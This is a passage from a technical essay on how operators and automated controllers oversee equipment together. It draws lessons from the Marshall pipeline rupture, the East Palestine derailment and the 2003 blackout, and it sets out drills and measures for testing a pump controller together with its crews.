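4. Seek an independent check from a person or instrument that does not rely on the disputed readings.
5. Set a time limit that runs from the first alarm, and do not extend it on the strength of an explanation that nobody has checked.
6. Give any one person the power to stop. Others may argue against the stop, but only new evidence can end it.
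7. Hand over doubts in writing, including alarms that have cleared.
8. Restart only on positive evidence that the equipment is sound.

For the second and third steps, the night shift could have drawn up a table like this:

| Observation | Oil drained away | Pipe burst near Marshall | Faulty instruments or software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure at Marshall during the shutdown | Falls gradually | Falls to zero within seconds | Appears to fall to zero only if several sensors fail together |
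| Vapour in the computer model | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Pressure after refilling | Rises | Stays near zero | Rises, though the reading may not |
| Oil received at Sarnia | Catches up with the input | Stays far short | Catches up with the input |
| Ground near Marshall | Clean | Oil and a strong smell | Clean |

Staff relied mostly on the vapour, which was the least useful sign in the table for telling drainage from a rupture. They already had readings for three of the other signs.

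The last row required someone on the ground, and such a check can still fail if it is made in the wrong place. At 7:51 a.m. an electrician at the Marshall station told the control centre that he had walked the station and found no oil. He was right, but the rupture was 0.6 miles away. A shift lead called him at 9:49 to ask what he had seen, according to the NTSB's control-room report. Neither call led anyone to walk the pipeline itself. Because of the 9:49 call, the NTSB went slightly too far when it wrote in its final report that it had found no evidence that control-centre staff had sought information from anyone near Marshall.

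For the last step, positive evidence could come from a patrol along the suspected section and proof that the closed section held its pressure. The Marshall station had shown zero pressure for ten hours. The plan to try again and watch the result was a kind of test, but it would spill oil if the pipe had burst.

#### When each step would have mattered

The next table estimates when each step could have changed the outcome, counting from the rupture at 5:58 p.m. The event times come from the NTSB, but the effects are inferences.

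| Step | Minute | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safer state | 606 | The line was already stopped. Keeping it stopped because of the alarm would have prevented the first restart |
| Rival explanations | 7 | A possible rupture would have been on record when the analyst first blamed column separation |
| Predictions | About 642 | More oil had gone in than drainage and deliveries could explain, so the pumps would have stopped about 23 minutes earlier |
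| Independent check | 7 to 606 | A patrol beyond the station, or a call to the 911 dispatcher later in the evening, would probably have revealed the leak before the restart |
| Time limit | 616 | About 66,000 gallons would have gone in instead of 683,436, if the line had then stayed shut |
| Power to stop | 791 | The terminal operator at Sarnia, who suspected a leak, could have blocked the second restart |
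| Written doubts | 122 to 152 | The night shift would have known about the pressure loss and the alarms before restarting |
| Evidence of soundness | 606 | With zero pressure at Marshall, there would have been no restart |

Preventing both restarts would have kept about 683,000 gallons out of the broken line. Preventing only the second would have kept out roughly 260,000 to 290,000 gallons, depending on which figure for the first restart is right. The larger saving includes the smaller one, so the two cannot be added.

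Closing the valves sooner might have achieved little by itself. During the planned shutdown, closed valves isolated 75 miles of pipe around the rupture, compared with 2.95 miles after the gas worker's call. Even 2.95 miles of this pipe hold about 550,000 gallons, far more than the 160,000 that escaped, not counting what escaped during the restarts.

Most of these steps existed at Enbridge in some form. For example, operators could stop a line without fear of punishment. But that authority helps little if a colleague's explanation is enough to override it. The terminal operator in Sarnia told investigators that the analyst had dismissed his concern and that he had been too busy to pursue it.

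The full procedure would be too expensive for every alarm. Enbridge's analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per twelve-hour shift in 2010, or about 1,200 to 3,100 a year, and most were not leaks. It would make more sense to reserve the patrol and the restart conditions for alarms that come with another sign, such as a collapse in pressure. On Line 6B, even patrolling after every alarm blamed on column separation would have required only three patrols in the year before the rupture.

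### A bearing that was hotter than its reading

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing on its 23rd car failed. Detectors beside the track had measured the bearings' temperature from outside as the train passed. The NTSB's preliminary report that month gave three readings for the failing bearing:

| Detector | Above air temperature | Result |
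|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 38 °F (21 °C) | No action |
| Salem, about 11 miles further on | 103 °F (57 °C) | A non-critical alert to an analyst |
| East Palestine, about 19 miles further on | 253 °F (141 °C) | A critical alarm to the crew |

Under the railroad's limits, a crew had to stop and inspect the train when a bearing read 170 °F or more above the air temperature, and a reading above 200 °F was critical. The Salem reading of 103 °F above the air temperature was well below the level for stopping, but it was misleading because the outside of the bearing did not show its true temperature. An NTSB investigator quoted in Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024) said that fire burns hotter than that, so the detector should in theory have sent a critical alarm.

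One analyst, working from home, was monitoring alerts from every detector on the railroad. He did not see the one from Salem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024). He had no formal breaks for lunch or the bathroom. But the railroad's rules required no action on a single elevated reading. In *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024), the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) names the desk's procedures and staffing as possible contributing factors. The procedures look more important, because more staff following the same rules would still have let the train continue.

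The analyst could have known that the reading had risen by 65 °F in about 11 miles and that the next detector was about 19 miles away. If the reading kept rising at the same rate, it would be roughly 215 °F at that detector, above the critical limit. He had no way to know the temperature inside the bearing, or to tell from the alert alone whether the bearing was about to fail or merely warm.

A rule based on the rate of increase and the distance to the next detector might therefore have stopped the train at Salem. This is a hindsight inference, and such a rule might also stop many trains with sound bearings. Testing it would require records of how often sound bearings warm up as quickly.

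The crew got its first warning at East Palestine and began to brake, but too late. Thirty-eight cars derailed, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* cites the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, the railroad's procedures and the spacing of the detectors. Better reasoning could have justified a precautionary stop, but the analyst would have needed closer or better detectors to be much more certain, whereas the staff at Marshall already had enough data to recognise the rupture.

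### When acting causes the harm

After the derailment, the railroad made the opposite kind of mistake. Crews opened five tank cars and burned the vinyl chloride inside because the railroad feared it was polymerising, a reaction that releases heat and could have burst a tank. According to Salem News, the railroad acted against independent advice from the chemical's manufacturer, whose experts had said that no such reaction was occurring, and the NTSB concluded that the burn was unnecessary.

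People made that decision, but automatic equipment can make the same kind of mistake much faster. In northern Ohio on 14 August 2003, several power lines failed after touching trees. The voltage fell and the current on the remaining lines rose. A protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, was watching an important line called Sammis-Star. It calculated the ratio

$$Z=\frac{V}{I}$$

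where *V* is the voltage and *I* the current. A short circuit lowers this ratio, but so does a severe overload. For example, if the voltage falls to 90% of normal and the current rises to 180%, the ratio is half its normal value without any short circuit.

Just before 4:06 p.m., the relay on the Sammis-Star line treated the overload as a short circuit and disconnected the line. The power shifted to other lines, which also overloaded and disconnected, and within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost electricity. In its 2004 final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force identified the loss of Sammis-Star as the event that started the uncontrolled spread. It concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand could have averted the blackout.

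The line was badly overloaded and could not have carried that load indefinitely. But disconnecting it was the wrong response, because demand stayed the same and neighbouring lines had to carry the power instead. Cutting off some customers would have reduced the load on all the lines.

"Always stop" is therefore a bad rule, even though stopping would have been right at Marshall. The procedure's first step has to name a safer state for the particular equipment, which may be reduced demand on an overloaded power grid or a running spare for the cooling pump. Where equipment has to act within seconds, nobody has time for the other seven steps, so engineers have to compare the rival explanations in advance, when they choose the relay's settings, and test whether a heavy load could look like a fault.

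### US rules for suspected pipeline ruptures

In 2022 the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, adopted rules on recognising ruptures and closing valves. The rules define a "notification of potential rupture", which may come from instruments, employees, local responders or the public. Justia's *Louisiana Administrative Code*, which reproduces the federal wording for liquid pipelines, gives the main trigger as an unanticipated or unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes. A company can use a different limit if its written procedures document an operational need. CustomsMobile's *Notification of potential rupture* gives the same trigger for gas pipelines.

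Besides pressure, triggers can include an unexplained change in flow or in how equipment is working, and a fire, an explosion or a sudden large release near the line.

The rules as adopted in 2022 divide the response into two stages:

| Stage | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| From notification to identification | Decide, under written procedures, whether a rupture has really occurred | No fixed number of minutes |
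| From identification to isolation | Close the valves needed to limit the release | As soon as practicable, and within 30 minutes |

The 30-minute deadline applies to the special shut-off valves that the rules require on most larger pipelines built or replaced after 10 April 2023. An old line such as the original Line 6B would need them only if its owner replaced a long enough section.

The sections on notification and shut-off valves were still in the federal code in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's list. In June 2026, eCFR's *Transportation of Hazardous Liquids by Pipeline*, the government's online edition of the code, noted that published documents would change the material further. A company therefore has to check the wording in force when it writes its procedures.

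At Marshall, the pressure fell from several hundred pounds per square inch to zero, far more than the 10% in the rules, but staff believed that the shutdown and column separation explained it. The rules therefore leave a gap, because a company that accepts a wrong explanation may decide that no notification has occurred.

The 30-minute limit also starts only when the company identifies a rupture. At Marshall, the rupture went undiscovered for 17 hours, but staff would still have met the deadline because they closed the valves about one minute after the gas worker's call. To limit such delays, a company can add a deadline to its own procedures that starts at the first large pressure loss, whatever the suspected cause, and keep the line shut until someone has checked it.

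## Testing the operators and the controller together

At Marshall, the leak-detection software raised an alarm within five minutes of the rupture, and the operator on duty had 29 years of experience. The software and the staff might both have passed separate tests, but they failed together because one colleague's explanation was enough for the staff to disregard the alarm.

The same thing can happen with the cooling pump. Suppose the controller by itself detects 90% of damage, and operators working without it detect 70%. If their errors were independent and either could stop the pump, together they would detect 97%. But suppose the operators trust the controller so much that they check only a fifth of the cases in which it gives no warning, and they also reject 5% of its correct warnings. Together they then detect

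$$0.90\times0.95+0.10\times0.2\times0.7\approx0.87$$

of the damage, less than the controller alone. Separate tests would not reveal how often operators check or reject, because people do both differently when they have a controller to rely on.

### Complacency, bias and lost skill

*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automatic system less closely than its reliability justifies. *Automation bias* means accepting its output instead of examining the evidence. An operator may miss damage because no warning came, or stop an undamaged pump because of a false warning.

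*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both problems. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. An operator who has only the pump to watch during a drill will therefore look more alert than on a real night shift.

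The controller's first error after a long run of correct output is an especially informative test of its operators. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied such first errors in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* and distinguished wrong advice from missing advice. Drills should include both kinds of error, since an operator may be good at rejecting a wrong diagnosis but poor at noticing damage the controller has missed.

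Operators lose manual skill more slowly than they lose track of what the system is doing. An operator who has not set the pump's speed by hand for a year may understand exactly what is happening and still be too slow to take over. Experiments that last a few hours can't measure this loss of skill. If their participants struggle after the automation breaks down, it is more likely because they have lost track of the system.

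### Does more automation make its failures worse?

The *lumberjack effect* is the idea that more automation improves performance while it works and makes things worse when it fails, as taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend it, partly on the basis of a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch and co-authors published in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked the degrees and the results, then correlated the two rankings:

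| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off was strongest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This evidence is weaker than the size of the correlation suggests, because only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. The rankings also record only whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were, and most participants were students.

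Results from licensed control-room crews are different. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had crews carry out procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator with varying levels of automation. Crews had better situation awareness with more automation, and the predicted effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

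Wickens and colleagues reply that the computer aid in this study never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, and an aid that still works may well help a crew deal with that. They also object that eight crews per condition may be too few, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that it tested whether crews knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

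The first objection is convincing, since the effect concerns help that goes wrong. But it only removes evidence against the effect. It does not show that licensed crews suffer from it, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open. Mary Cummings described a drone experiment with mixed results in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). Supervising a computer helped people in normal conditions but could slow them in a simulated accident, though they did no worse than with manual control.

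Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped with automation of individual components, but they could not repeat the result for automation that carried out procedures. For the pump, the safest reading is that software that recommends a stop needs more drills than software that only displays the wear, and a clearer screen may not replace those extra drills.

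### People and software compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis with newer studies, using 1,955 results that compare the combination with people alone and 171 that compare it with the better of people alone or AI alone. The figures below are differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

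| Comparison | Vaccaro and colleagues | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

An owner who made only the first comparison would conclude that the controller helps the operators and would miss that the operators make the controller's results worse.

Much depends on who is better at the task. When the AI alone outperformed the people, adding them lowered performance by 0.54. When the people were better, the pair beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from one set of experiments with the same interface and the same AI accuracy:

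| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. An operator estimating wear from the pump's screen is probably closer to the first row, because the controller can compare months of readings. An operator with a portable flow meter has evidence that the controller lacks, and may move closer to the second row.

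*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. But the 2026 analysis again found a loss. Results also vary so widely between experiments that neither average can predict what will happen in a particular control room.

*Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people and an AI together did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks. The study tested a common argument for human oversight, that people can handle cases unlike anything in the software's training data. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference on average, although some display experiments found benefits.

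In more than 95% of the combinations analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and software in advance. Those showed a small gain, which could have been due to chance. Dividing the work this way is still worth trying on the pump. For example, the controller could derate the pump without approval while the operator concentrates on readings the controller does not use.

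### Control-room studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent simulator studies are closer to the pump operator's job, but several are very small. *AutoGraph* (2025) tested six graduate students on a full-scope simulator of a gas-cooled nuclear plant, with a reward for the fastest to create time pressure. They marked each step on a card before and after doing it, and nobody left out a step. By the same calculation as for 30 trials without a miss, this result rules out only that more than about 39% of operators would leave out a step.

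*NuHF Claw* (2026) tested software that supports operators during a reactor shutdown, with three graduate students on a similar simulator. Studies of this size can show that the software runs and that people can use it, but not how often an operator would accept its mistakes.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) is a better model for a plant's own programme. In that study, 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in a simulated formaldehyde plant in four groups of 23, each with different kinds of support. One group had an AI decision aid. Comparing the groups can separate the effect of the aid from that of better alarms or on-screen procedures. But with only 23 people per group, if about half of each group responds correctly, two groups would have to differ by roughly 29 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

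Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by Marot and colleagues for a power grid AI agent that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low. A drill could test whether the alert comes early enough by measuring how long operators need to understand the grid's condition before they can act.

Plants can use students for some of the testing. *Novices as models of expert operators* concludes that students can stand in for experts to identify workload problems in nuclear control rooms. This finding doesn't extend to estimating how often a licensed crew would miss damage. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also draws on experiments with licensed operators and on a database of their training scenarios. A group of power stations could pool its drill results in a similar database.

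### Drills with hidden damage

In a drill, the instructor adds damage to the simulated pump without telling the crew. The controller should receive the resulting sensor readings and respond as it would in service. The simulator must use a different damage model from the one the estimator uses, or the drills will never test the controller under model error.

| Drill | What is really wrong | Controller's output | Correct response |
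|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warning | Impeller near failure | "Near failure" | Start the spare, stop the pump |
| Wrong diagnosis | Bypass valve leaking | "Impeller worn" | Use the portable flow meter, then close the valve |
| Silence | Impeller worn | No warning, because the estimate has frozen | Notice the rising speed command |
| Deceived by a sensor | Impeller worn, flow meter reading 11% high | "Normal" | Notice that the heat balance fails |
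| False alarm | Nothing | "Near failure" | Check, then keep running |
| Restart | Impeller near failure after an automatic stop | "Ready to restart" | Keep the pump stopped until a crew has opened it |
| Takeover | Automatic speed control has failed | Control passes to the operator | Hold the flow by hand |
| Quiet shift | Nothing | "Normal" | Leave the pump running |

In the sensor drill, the flow meter's error hides the wear, so speed and flow both look normal. The cooling water still warms more than it should, and the drill tests whether anyone looks at the temperatures.

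Operators who expect damage in every simulator session will watch more closely than they do at work. But if damage is rare, the sessions produce few cases to learn from. Suppose twelve crews each have two sessions a month. The plant would collect 144 damage cases a year if half the sessions included damage, but only about 14 if one in twenty did. Frequent damage is better for testing diagnosis and rare damage is better for testing attention, so the plant should run both kinds of session and report their results separately.

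Each case should be tested in three arrangements. In the first, crews get the readings and ordinary alarms without the controller's estimates. In the second, the analyst replays the same readings through the controller with no crew present. In the third, other crews get the readings, the alarms and the controller's estimates. No crew should see a case twice, and the instructor should rotate the crews so that the best ones don't all end up in one arrangement.

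#### What to measure

*Time to recognise damage* runs from the first reading that could have revealed the damage until the crew names it or acts on it. Some crews never recognise the damage, and leaving them out makes the average time look shorter. The plant should therefore report the share of crews that recognised the damage before the deadline, along with the median time for all crews.

The *share of wrong restarts* is the number of times a crew restarted damaged equipment, divided by the number of times it could have done so. The *share of needless stops* is the number of stops without damage, divided by the number of cases without damage. Crews can improve either figure by always stopping or never stopping, so neither means much without the other and the number of misses.

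To compare confidence with accuracy, the instructor asks each crew for the probability of damage before revealing the answer. The *Brier score* summarises the errors:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability of damage, *o* is 1 if there was damage and 0 if not, and *n* is the number of cases. Lower scores are better. A crew that always answers 50%, which gives no information, scores 0.25. A crew that is 90% confident in every verdict but right only 60% of the time scores 0.33, which is worse than always answering 50%.

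### When the pair does worse than the controller

All the numbers in the next two tables are invented. They describe 200 drills, half with damage and half without.

| Invented results | Operators alone | Controller alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage found, of 100 | 68 | 88 | 81 |
| Needless stops, of 100 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Median time to recognise damage | 24 minutes | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
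| Correct decisions, of 200 | 148 | 176 | 167 |

The pair is better than the operators and worse than the controller, which is the usual pattern in the meta-analyses. It is worse on cases with damage and on cases without, so the ranking would be the same however rare damage is in service. To find the cause, the analyst sorts the cases by what the controller did:

| Invented breakdown | Cases | Right: operators alone | Right: controller alone | Right: both |
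|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned of real damage | 88 | 61 | 88 | 77 |
| Missed real damage | 12 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Gave a false alarm | 12 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| No damage, no warning | 88 | 71 | 88 | 84 |

The largest loss is in the first row, where operators rejected 11 correct warnings. If they had accepted those, the operators and controller together would have made 178 correct decisions, more than the controller alone. More lectures against trusting automation too much would make this loss worse. The instructor should ask what evidence each crew had for rejecting the warning, and the plant could require an independent check before anyone rejects one.

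The second row suggests complacency. Operators working alone found seven of the twelve cases that the controller missed, but they found only four when they had the controller. The third row suggests automation bias. Operators working alone correctly left nine of the twelve pumps running, but after a false alarm they left only two running.

Screen records can narrow the cause further. If the crew never opened the temperature readings, the problem is monitoring. If they opened them and misread them, they need training or a better display. If they understood the damage but waited for someone's approval, the problem is who has the authority to act, which neither training nor software will fix.

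The operators changed 15 of the controller's right answers into wrong ones and 6 of its wrong answers into right ones. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. Cases from the same crew are also not independent, so the 200 drills give only moderate evidence that the operators and controller together do worse than the controller alone.

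The totals also aren't enough to decide whether to remove the operators. If the four misses they caught would have damaged the reactor, and rejecting the eleven warnings would have led only to replacing an impeller, the plant should keep the operators and try to reduce the rejections.

### Keeping the results true in service

The plant should regularly have each operator take manual control of the simulated pump without notice, and record how long the operator takes to steady the flow. Operators returning from a long leave, like the evening operator at Marshall, should do this before their first shift back. Operators can also practice on the real pump during the monthly full-speed test by setting the speed by hand, provided the spare is ready.

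**Opening up equipment.** If maintenance staff open pumps only after alarms, they learn how many alarms were false but nothing about the damage that caused no alarm. Suppose a company has 100 pumps, and in one year 20 of them cause alarms. Staff open all 20 and find damage in 12. They also open 16 of the 80 quiet pumps, chosen at random, and find damage in one. The estimated share of damage that the system detects is

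$$\frac{D_A}{D_A+N_Q\,d_Q/n_Q}=\frac{12}{12+80\times1/16}\approx71\%$$

*D_A* is the number of damaged pumps found after alarms, *N_Q* the number of quiet pumps, *n_Q* the number of quiet pumps opened and *d_Q* the number of those found damaged. If the company had not opened any quiet pumps, it would have seen no misses. The estimate is rough, because finding one damaged pump in 16 is consistent with anywhere from one to about 24 damaged pumps among the 80 quiet ones. This puts the share of damaged pumps detected between 33% and 92%. Repeating the inspections every year narrows this range.

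A station with one pump can open it for inspection at planned shutdowns, regardless of the readings, and share the results with other stations. Staff should measure the gap before cleaning or adjusting anything, because either can alter the evidence of the pump's condition. They should also test the pump after closing it, because opening it can cause damage.

For each overruled alarm, the record should contain the readings at the time, the operator's reason and what a later inspection found. Without the inspection, nobody can tell a good decision from a lucky one. The record should also include accepted alarms, because an operator who is often right to overrule may be overruling everything in a year with little damage.

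A software update can make the controller more accurate and still make the operators and controller perform worse together. Suppose an update raises the share of damage detected from 88% to 92%, but the new version misses sensor drift that the old one caught. Operators who have learned to leave drift to the controller will not look for it. After any change to the software, a sensor or an alarm limit, the analyst should replay all the stored drills. If the controller makes different errors in the replay, or if the operator's screen has changed, the plant should not rely on the old results until crews have done new drills.

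### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor may have only a day or two at the plant, so it helps to ask for records that are hard to assemble afterwards:

- Results for operators alone, the controller alone and both on the same cases, including the crews that never recognised the damage.
- The list of inserted faults, who chose them, and what the crews knew beforehand. It should include drills in which the controller was wrong, silent and deceived by a sensor.
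- Every drill that a crew failed, and what the plant changed as a result. If no crew has ever failed, the drills are probably too easy.
- Inspection reports from pumps opened after quiet periods, with the rule for choosing them.
- Overruled alarms and what inspectors later found.
- Takeover times for each operator, with the date of the last practice.
- The software versions and sensors used in the drills, next to those installed today.

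The auditor should also visit the control room at night and ask the operator to get a flow reading from an instrument the controller doesn't use. This takes a few minutes and shows whether the legal duty to make oversight effective makes any practical difference on that shift.

### What no drill can show

A drill can include only damage that someone has thought of. The instructor can insert a frozen estimate or a drifting meter, but not a kind of shaft crack that nobody at the plant has considered. Old accident reports and maintenance staff from other plants can suggest more kinds of damage to include, but the list will still be incomplete.

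Drills also can't establish very low failure rates, because that would take thousands of independent cases. They can't fully reproduce the pressure of a real decision either. Stopping the pump in a simulator loses no production, so nobody has to explain the loss to a manager. A crew that stops the pump promptly in every drill may hesitate when doing so would shut down the power station.

Finally, operators know that a simulator session will end within hours and that something may happen. On the real pump, years may pass between cases of serious damage. A random inspection after a quiet period can reveal damage that both the operators and the controller missed, but it cannot show whether an operator would have noticed the readings starting to change at four in the morning.
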